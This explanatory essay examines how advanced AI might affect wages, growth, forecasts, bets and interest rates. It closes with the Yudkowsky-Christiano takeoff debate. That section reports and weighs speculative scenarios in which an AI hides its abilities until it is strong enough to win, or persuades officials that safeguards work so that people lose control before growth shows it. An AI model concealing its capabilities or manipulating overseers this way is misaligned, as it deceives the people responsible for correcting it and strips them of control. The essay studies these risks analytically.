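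Restrepo expects machines to take over all the "bottleneck" work that growth depends on, such as producing energy. People might keep some "supplementary" work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality or crafts. In April, Fortune (2026) said that most human work would escape automation because it isn't important enough to replace. That sounds more reassuring than the paper, where Restrepo calls this a possibility and models such jobs as staying human because they pay less than a machine would cost.

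Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn more. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no computing at all. In the worked example, the final wage of 1.0 is only about a fifth of the peak, but it is no lower than the wage with no automation.

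Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a published reply, that real economies are already partly automated, so Restrepo's proof doesn't guarantee that today's workers would gain. They also point to scarce inputs such as rare minerals, for which workers in an AGI-free zone would have to compete with AGI firms. Restrepo acknowledges this competition but expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy.

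How suddenly wages fall depends on whether computing or software limits automation. Firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly if computing is scarce, but if it is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. This capacity has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in about seven years. A software breakthrough could therefore cut wages in one profession quickly, but a collapse in every occupation at once would probably require more hardware.

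### Early evidence from the labor market

The best-known sign that AI is displacing workers comes from the records of ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. In the August 2026 revision, with data to June, these workers' employment was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

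The 19 percent is the relative gap in employment between exposed jobs and other jobs, not the share of jobs lost. It would appear if employment fell 5 percent in exposed jobs and rose 17 percent in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that the pattern weakens when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. But the gap has widened steadily, and it should have stopped growing by now if it were only a leftover from the hiring boom after the pandemic.

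Other researchers have found little change. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that the acceleration began before AI was in wide use. It also found no visible relation between a job's exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a labor market that was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours by 2024.

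These findings are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small group. If they made up 2 percent of the workforce, a shortfall of 19 percent would be less than half a percent of all jobs, too little to noticeably change the national mix of occupations. Employers may also find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff, in which case average pay and hours would hardly change at first.

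None of this shows how close the economy is to the wage peak in Korinek and Suh's model. Even the US labor share, now at its lowest on record, is a poor signal, because in the model's worked example the labor share falls from the start, while wages more than quadruple before they fall.

### The Citrini scenario and falling demand

On February 22, 2026, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* brought the fear that AI could enrich the economy and ruin its workers to a mass audience. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028 and presented it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent by that date, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

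In the scenario, the crisis happens because AI works as well as investors hope. Firms replace office workers with AI agents, the laid-off workers spend less, and firms with weaker sales cut costs by buying more AI. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) adds that the damage spreads to the $13 trillion home mortgage market, where most borrowers repay out of their salaries, and to private credit, which consists of loans from investment funds rather than banks, mostly to companies.

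Share prices fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (Hybrid Horizons, 2026), a rebuttal, notes that IBM lost about 13 percent that day. The timing is weak evidence that the essay caused the fall, and even if it did, that would show only that investors were nervous.

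Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. According to Fortune (2026), he used current economic data to argue against the scenario. Such data can show that mass displacement had not begun in early 2026, but they cannot rule it out for 2028.

A stronger objection is to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches the people who used to earn it. GDP counts goods and services that somebody buys, plus unsold stock, so it cannot keep rising for long while households cut back unless someone else spends more.

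Suppose firms replace staff and move $100 billion a year from wages to profits. The staff would have spent $90 billion of it, but the owners spend only $40 billion. Total spending falls by $50 billion unless firms invest that much more, for example in data centers. That investment would keep GDP from falling, although more of GDP would consist of machines and less of things people consume. Without it, sales and output fall, causing a recession.

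Governments and central banks can fight a recession by sending people money and cutting interest rates. A long slump like Citrini's therefore requires a policy failure as well as very capable AI. Policy could fail if layoffs come faster than legislatures act. Lower interest rates might also help less than usual, since people without a salary can't easily borrow, and firms could borrow to automate more.

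Korinek and Suh's model cannot settle this question because it has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household collects the profits instead and can still buy everything the economy produces. In reality, the people who lose wages are mostly not the people who gain profits.

### What redistribution could fix

Ownership of capital is far more concentrated than the ability to work. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the US scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for holdings of public stock. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give these figures in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of proposals for sharing the gains from AI.

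Korinek and Suh favor policies that share the income from physical capital, including chips and robots. A government could tax that income and pay everyone a basic income, or give everyone a stake in the capital itself, which they call universal basic capital. They argue that once AI can do every essential task, hardware is the essential input that grows most slowly, so almost all income goes to its owners. Taxes on wages would then raise very little.

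In the worked example, workers earn 1.0 and capital earns 10 after full automation. A 37 percent tax on capital income, paid out to workers, would return their income to its peak of 4.7, and owners would still keep two and a half times what they earned when wages peaked. A slightly higher tax would leave both groups better off than they were at that peak.

That calculation assumes that the government can tax all of the capital. If foreigners it could not tax owned 60 percent, the rate on the rest would have to be 91 percent. Many countries own little of the AI industry, so their workers could lose wages without their governments gaining much to redistribute. Growiec and colleagues add that the loss to a country's people is the same whether the income goes to foreign owners or to an AI that no human controls.

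The effect of a tax also depends on its timing. Before full automation, new capital raises wages, so a heavy tax that discourages investment could bring forward the wage collapse it is meant to soften. Once machines can do everything, more capital no longer raises wages in the basic model, so discouraging investment no longer harms wages.

Governments could instead slow automation down. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year case, a planner who wants the highest wage growth starts slowing automation in year 14, and wages keep rising. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all of what it could have produced. Letting automation continue and taxing and sharing the output would leave everyone richer, if the machines' owners allowed it.

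Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power. Workers today can put pressure on employers and governments by refusing to work, but they would lose that leverage in an economy that didn't need their labor. Restrepo makes a similar point about purpose, arguing that people would lose the sense that others depend on their work. A basic income would restore neither the leverage nor the sense of purpose, and a later government could cut it. Broad ownership of capital would be harder to take away, and workers would have a better chance of winning it while firms still needed them.

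## A survey of forecasters and a bet on 15 percent growth

Models of AI and the economy can produce almost any growth rate, depending on their inputs, so it takes judgment to decide which results to expect. Researchers have surveyed experts about what they expect, and five people have bet a total of $300,000 on whether growth will explode by 2033.

In the most detailed survey, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. People in the AI world have publicly suggested rates of 10 to 30 percent or more. Better AI alone is therefore unlikely to persuade economists to expect such rapid growth. The survey is weaker evidence about how such AI would affect growth, because many respondents may not have taken the scenario literally.

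### The survey and its three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and half worked on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, which are mostly about world politics. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

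Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts who received an invitation finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who didn't. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for people who took part because they already had strong views on AI.

Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030.

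| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |
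| Average chance economists gave it | 38.6 percent | 47.4 percent | 14.0 percent |

The survey counted AI as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The ability did not have to be in use, and respondents were reminded that regulation or social norms could delay adoption. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 percent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

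### How much growth each group expected

The next table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, first all things considered and then assuming rapid AI progress. The last column shows the range in which the typical respondent put 80 percent of the probability.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid | Range for 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
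| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3 to 9.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 2.5 to 7.1 percent |

The forecasts for 2025–29 look more cautious than they are because they are five-year averages, and AI reaches the rapid level only at the end of the period. Growth in Anthropic's substantial scenario also averages only about 3.6 percent over those years, even though it reaches 5.4 percent in the final year, if growth without AI is 2 percent.

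The forecasts for the late 2040s are harder to explain. By then firms would have had more than 15 years to adopt AI that was already better than people at most things, and the AI would presumably have kept improving. Robots that could work in any home or factory would also remove most of the weak links that hold growth back in Jones and Tonetti's model.

In their written comments, economists mostly pointed to slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. These are good reasons to expect a delay of about ten years, but most should have faded by 2045.

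Two things may have kept the growth forecasts low. Respondents who departed from the rapid scenario mostly assumed that robots would improve more slowly than it described, in which case weak links would still limit growth. The 3.5 percent is therefore probably best read as a forecast for a world with excellent office AI and mediocre robots. The survey website also displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues think this may have anchored respondents to it.

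In the rapid scenario, the economists seemed to expect a typical household to receive only a small part of the gains from growth. Their growth rates would make the US economy about 2.3 times its 2025 size by 2050, but they expected the median household's income, after inflation, to reach only $100,000, which is 24 percent more than in 2023. They also expected the labor share to fall from 55 to 45 percent and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent. The medians come from separate questions, so they need not fit together exactly.

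Their preferred remedy seems small compared with those forecasts. Seventy-two percent supported retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers. Only 14 percent supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. Several economists said that retraining might not keep up with automation in the rapid scenario.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about the economy

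Forecasters can disagree because they expect different levels of AI capability, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To separate these two sources of disagreement, Karger and colleagues pooled all the growth rates that economists thought possible and measured their variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They grouped the slow and moderate scenarios together and split the variance into four parts.

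| Source of the variance in growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent |

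Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Where they disagree with each other, differences over how a given level of AI would affect growth account for about 50 times as much variance as differences over how likely rapid progress is.

Half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance between about 7 and 20 percent. If, for example, one economist says 7 percent and another says 20, and both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 13 percent of that point, or 0.13 points. If they agree on the chance of rapid progress but one expects growth to be one point lower in every scenario, their forecasts differ by a full point.

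The result therefore arises partly because the economists expect even very capable AI to add only about a point to growth, which limits how much their disagreement about AI can affect their forecasts. If both economists in the example thought it would add 20 points, the same difference over its likelihood would put their forecasts 2.6 points apart. Grouping the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI, because economists differed widely over which of those two was more likely. Respondents may also have imagined very different levels of AI capability in the rapid scenario, some barely meeting its definition and others far exceeding it.

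The economist Tom Cunningham looked at published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists estimates ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 points of extra growth a year to 30 points from Epoch AI's GATE model. The inputs behind these numbers mostly support him. An International Monetary Fund estimate for Europe, 0.2 points a year, uses Acemoglu's figures for exposed tasks, profitable tasks and savings. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 0.15 points uses his figure for the profitable share. These low estimates all assume something like the AI of 2023, so they are not independent evidence that AI will do little. GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate everything.

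But the list mixes predictions with what-ifs. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect 30 percent growth in the next ten years. The list also includes Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, which their model produces if AI automates all work within 20 years, but they did not predict that it would.

Cunningham explains why published estimates differ, but the survey is a better guide to how forecasts would change if economists changed their minds about AI. Judging by the medians, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, still far below 15 percent. A second panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than the original respondents did but gave almost the same economic forecasts.

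### Why long arguments changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts.

The institute could not reward accuracy on a question that may not be settled until 2100, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the other group would say, which required understanding that group's arguments. This also gave participants a reason to explain themselves clearly. Asterisk Magazine reports that by the end the superforecasters' estimate had dropped to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' was still 25 percent, widening the gap from a factor of five to a factor of ten.

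The tournament had covered dozens of topics, so perhaps nobody had spent long enough on this one. The institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's arguments in a way that side accepted, but their forecasts did not converge either.

The explanation in the Asterisk Magazine essay, written by a skeptic who has been debating explosive growth since at least 2023, is that the arguments on both sides are weak. People start from beliefs formed over a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI, and weak evidence shouldn't change those beliefs much.

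To raise their probability of explosive growth from 2.5 percent (odds of 1 to 39) to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3), a superforecaster would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if such growth is coming as if it isn't. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Economic models don't provide evidence that strong. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others, so a reader can keep whichever belief they started with. Today's productivity figures also fit both views.

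The essay concedes that its explanation is partly circular, since it judges an argument's strength by whether it persuades. A strong argument can also fail because people are stubborn. One way to tell is to check whose predictions come true, and some predictions about AI can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted in six months typically took six to 18 months.

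That record is a reason to think the rapid scenario is more likely than the 12.6 percent that superforecasters gave it. It is much weaker evidence about growth, because Todd scored predictions about what AI could do, and the disagreement may be mainly about the economy.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Some forecasts are much higher than Dario Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15 percent growth. In the essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". In an August 2026 post that Elon Musk endorsed, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but his words could also mean two doublings in the decade, which would require about 15 percent a year.

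Moll and Imas are useful critics because they agree with the technologists about AI. They also agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. Normally, each additional machine adds less because there are too few people to run them all. That limit disappears if machines can do all the work.

Suppose each dollar's worth of machines then produces B dollars of output a year. The economy invests a share s of its output in new machines, and a fraction d of the old ones wears out. The stock of machines, and output with it, grows at this rate:

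growth = s × B − d

If the economy invests 25 percent of its output, 10 percent of machines wear out each year, and machines produce 40 cents a year per dollar of cost (B = 0.4), investment only replaces the worn-out machines and growth is zero. If machines produce a dollar a year instead (B = 1), the economy grows 15 percent a year indefinitely. Neither value of B is obviously absurd, so a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth.

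Moll and Imas doubt that growth like that will happen within 10 to 15 years, because all five of Moll's conditions would have to hold: fast automation throughout the economy, continued spending on what AI automates, buyers for the extra output, no ruinous cyber incident, and automated research.

A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is if readers treat the conditions as independent. Five independent conditions, each 70 percent likely, would all hold only 17 percent of the time. These conditions are linked, since AI that automated research would also speed up automation everywhere else. Automated research may not be necessary either, because the models Trammell and Korinek reviewed produce very fast growth from automating production alone. A cyber incident would have to do enormous damage or frighten investors for years to keep growth in single digits for long.

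Continued spending is the hardest condition to satisfy, because people may shift their spending to things that need human contact, messy jobs or scarce materials, which is the weak-links problem again. Most forecasts also leave out who would buy the output. According to an essay from the Bennett School of Public Policy, almost all economic studies of AI look at how much more firms could produce, and few consider what people would want it for. Despite these doubts, Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, which is more than the median economist in the survey expected from rapid AI progress.

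They suggest that technologists expect too much because they generalize from their own surroundings, where AI is changing everything, or because they like the mathematics of growth theory. They may be right, but economists who have spent their careers studying 2 percent growth could be expecting too little.

### The bet between MacAskill and Moll

In August 2026 Moll offered on X to bet against explosive growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, the computer scientist Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll. They set out the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

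| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak means that a recovery from a slump doesn't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 within a year, it would have grown by almost 16 percent but be only 4 percent above the peak. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bettors will adjust the payments for inflation. They have put no money aside, so the bet relies on their honor. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

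The stakes imply a probability. A person who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even if the chance of winning, p, satisfies:

4 × p = 1 × (1 − p), so p = 1 ÷ 5 = 20 percent

The bet breaks even at a 20 percent chance of fast growth, so we can infer only that MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher than that and Moll's side should think it is lower. For example, if Moll puts the chance at 2 percent, he expects to gain 0.98 × $10,000 − 0.02 × $40,000 = $9,000.

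Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* welcomed the bet as a sign of "a genuine and important disagreement" and sided with Moll. The bet is clearer than most public claims about AI and growth, but its odds don't reflect several important things.

In an economy growing that fast, the winners might already be rich and have little use for another $40,000. Adjusting for inflation doesn't correct for this. If a dollar were worth half as much to people in that world as in an ordinary one, the break-even condition would become 2 × p = 1 − p, and the dividing line would be 33 percent. Moll's side, likewise, would hardly miss the money they paid out.

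The bet also doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe. If AI killed everyone by 2033 without a boom first, Moll's side would win but couldn't collect the money, so a bettor would consider only the cases in which people survive. Someone who gave extinction a 10 percent chance and explosive growth a 20 percent chance would put the chance of explosive growth at 22 percent in the remaining 90 percent of cases, so their fear of extinction would hardly affect the odds they accepted.

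MacAskill could lose the bet even if growth transformed the economy. If income per person grew 14 percent a year from 2030 to 2033, Americans would be 69 percent richer after four years, and Moll would still win. Anthropic's extreme scenario would be a close call, because its 15.4 percent growth in total GDP would be about 15 percent per person after accounting for population growth. A growth explosion in 2036 would come too late for MacAskill, so someone who expected growth to take off around 2040, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast version, should have taken Moll's side. The terms don't depend on who receives the income, so MacAskill could win in a year when most people's wages fell.

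### What interest rates would reveal

Many more people bet on the future by buying bonds. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save and would rather borrow, while those who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

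In the simplest version of the theory, the real rate is roughly:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If it is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If savers have a γ of 1 and no impatience, and expect 2 percent growth for ten years, the ten-year real interest rate is 2 percent. If they come to believe there is a 20 percent chance that they will be ten times as rich after ten years, the rate rises to 4.0 percent. If they instead believe there is a 20 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, it rises to 4.3 percent. These rates are close because a dollar is worth very little to someone ten times as rich and nothing to someone dead. A jump in rates could therefore be a sign of a coming transformation, but it would not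 show whether people expect to become rich or to die.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, some going back to 1985. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. The evidence supports the theory for ordinary changes in growth, but none of these countries had growth near 30 percent.

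Ten-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded around 2 percent for most of 2025, up from about minus 1 percent in 2021. The increase followed a surge in inflation and sharp rate rises by central banks, and it only returned yields to their mid-2000s level. It gave little sign that investors expected explosive growth or extinction soon.

Investors could be wrong, and those who expect explosive growth can't easily profit from it, since a bet against long-term bonds may lose money for years before it pays off. The theory also assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. Workers who expected AI to destroy their wages would want to save more, which would push interest rates down. If the gains went mostly to a few owners of capital, rates might rise much less than in the example, even if explosive growth were coming.

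Stock prices are harder to interpret. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and Chow and colleagues conclude that the net effect could go either way. Investment by AI companies may be more informative. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calculates that if the spending is rational, it implies that AI will raise GDP by 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030. The newsletter treats 5 points as the most useful figure because the higher ones assume further productivity booms. Five points would put the economy between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios. Even 5 points may be too much to infer, since companies might build data centers mainly out of fear of falling behind their rivals.

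## Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether growth would give warning of catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both work on keeping advanced AI safe and expect it to eventually far surpass people. In late 2021 they argued online about what the world would look like during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects extraordinary economic growth during that period, which would give people several years' notice. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until a sudden event kills everyone.

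Healthy productivity figures would not be reassuring on either view. If Yudkowsky is right, they can't be used to judge the danger, while on Christiano's view, figures far better than any on record would be a warning of catastrophe.

### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

Christiano turned his view into a prediction that could be tested with statistics. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and to double over eight years before it first doubles in two.

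| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| About 25 years, the recent pace | 2.8 percent |
| 8 years | 9 percent |
| 4 years | 19 percent |
| 2 years | 41 percent |
| 1 year | 100 percent |

In this debate, a slow takeoff is one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, which is above even the 15 percent that MacAskill bet on. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling. Yudkowsky said he expected growth of about 5 percent a year until everyone dropped dead.

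In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explains why the speed of takeoff matters. In a slow takeoff, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to act. In a fast one, researchers need a working safety method before they have a dangerous system to test it on.

### The reasons on each side

Christiano's main reason is that very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI. Anyone who can build a remarkable machine could probably have built a somewhat worse one earlier, and investors would have paid for it because it would still be worth a great deal. He adds that ships, computers and chess programs all improved fairly smoothly. He thinks sudden leaps, such as the Go program AlphaGo's, happened where few people had been investing, and he expects far fewer of them once companies are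 spending trillions of dollars.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a powerful AI come first, but doubts that they come years earlier or have much effect. He gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. He also cites evolution, since chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but nothing like a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

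Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will not leave an easy improvement unused for long. That seems right, so the comparison with chimpanzees is a weak guide to timing. Yudkowsky can still cite the comparison as proof that a small change in design can sometimes bring a huge range of new abilities.

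They also disagree about how AI's ability to improve AI will develop. Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at this before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that a feedback loop can behave very differently just below a threshold than just above it, as in a reactor where each generation of neutrons produces the next. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a multiplication factor of 0.999 leaves none after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 million.

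The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's view that the difference would eventually be large, but not that it would appear quickly. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, their number takes 693 generations to double. A reactor goes through that many generations quickly, but a generation of AI has so far taken months to train and test. Crossing the threshold would bring a sudden catastrophe only if AI exceeded it by a wide margin or the generations became very short.

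Yudkowsky also gives two reasons why growth might stay ordinary even if AI improves smoothly. First, regulation and bureaucracy slow the use of new technology, so a self-driving car could exist for years before most people were allowed to buy one, whereas an AI that intended to destroy humanity wouldn't need permission to act. Second, such an AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win, and those abilities wouldn't add to growth while hidden because nobody would know they could sell them.

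The first of these fits what economists have found about slow adoption, although regulators can't hold back everything, since much software needs no approval. The second is more speculative. Concealment would keep growth down only if the most capable systems at every rival company hid what they could do, including from engineers whose job is to find profitable uses for them.

### How many years of warning

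Christiano later moved toward Yudkowsky's view by his own measure. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

His reasoning starts from a simple case in which AI can fully replace people, so world output is human output plus AI output. The result depends on how fast AI output grows. The next table assumes that human output grows 3 percent a year and shows world growth in each of the four years before output first doubles within a year.

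| AI's output each year | Four years before | Three years before | Two years before | Year before | Total over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 6 percent | 10 percent | 23 percent | 52 percent | 119 percent |
| Quadruples | 4 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent | 36 percent | 67 percent |
| Grows tenfold | 3 percent | 3 percent | 4 percent | 14 percent | 26 percent |

Only the first row is a slow takeoff, because it is the only one in which output doubles over the four years. In the second row, people would still have about two years' warning that something extraordinary was happening. Christiano put almost all of his fast-takeoff probability on cases near the boundary with slow takeoff, and less than 10 percent on a leap with almost no lead-up. He had therefore come to expect mainly a shorter warning rather than none. In the third row, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's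 view, growth looks normal until the final year, and official statistics for that year would arrive late and need revising.

Real economies have weak links, which would spread the acceleration over more years than the table shows. Christiano also expects slow construction of computers and limits on investment to prolong it. However, few people work on AI research, so AI that did as much work as a few million people could transform that field while adding little to the output of a world with billions of workers.

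A gradual takeoff can also leave little time. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

### Losing control before growth picks up

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Everyone might still be alive then, and the economy might look normal.

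Speeding up the whole economy requires AI cheap enough to replace millions of workers, along with new factories and products. Gaining political power might take much less. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for automating offices, but a political faction could afford it as a strategist. An AI with harmful aims could start by just helping to persuade officials that existing safeguards work and that critics are paranoid, which some respected people would be saying anyway. Or rival powers might keep their best AI for military use and never sell it.

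Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European states ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples had little chance of reversing this. Yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not accelerate sharply until around 1850.

The example shows that power can shift long before output does, but not that the shift would be hard to see, since people in Mexico could notice Cortés without GDP figures. Kokotajlo suggests watching for other signs, such as smaller AI failures that people can learn from, how many groups have advanced AI, and how worried people are. A reader on another forum where the essay was posted suggested watching AI companies' share prices, which could rise before output does. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come before growth accelerates or years after, so GDP is an unreliable warning sign.

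### What has happened since 2021

Alexander remarked that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's worlds "look the same until you are dead". US productivity growth of 2.4 percent over the past year is compatible with both views, because Christiano never said how soon the four-year doubling of output would start.

Ordinary growth rules out some combinations of beliefs. If world output is going to double within a single year starting in 2032, a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition requires growth to average about 19 percent a year from 2028 to 2031. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within three or four years can hardly expect a slow takeoff, because there is no longer time for one. But growth figures provide little evidence about whether dangerous AI is close.

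AI's abilities have developed more as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, which would speed up programming significantly before anything drastic happened. METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to more than a day, passing through the lengths in between, and MIT found steady gains on office tasks. But Yudkowsky had allowed for useful early systems, and the jump he fears would come at a level of ability beyond any that researchers have yet measured.

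AI has improved enormously since 2021 while adding little to total productivity, which counts in Yudkowsky's favor. If AI reached a dangerous level before firms had put its abilities to wide use, growth would have given no useful warning.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question to bet on: whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet, records that Christiano put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

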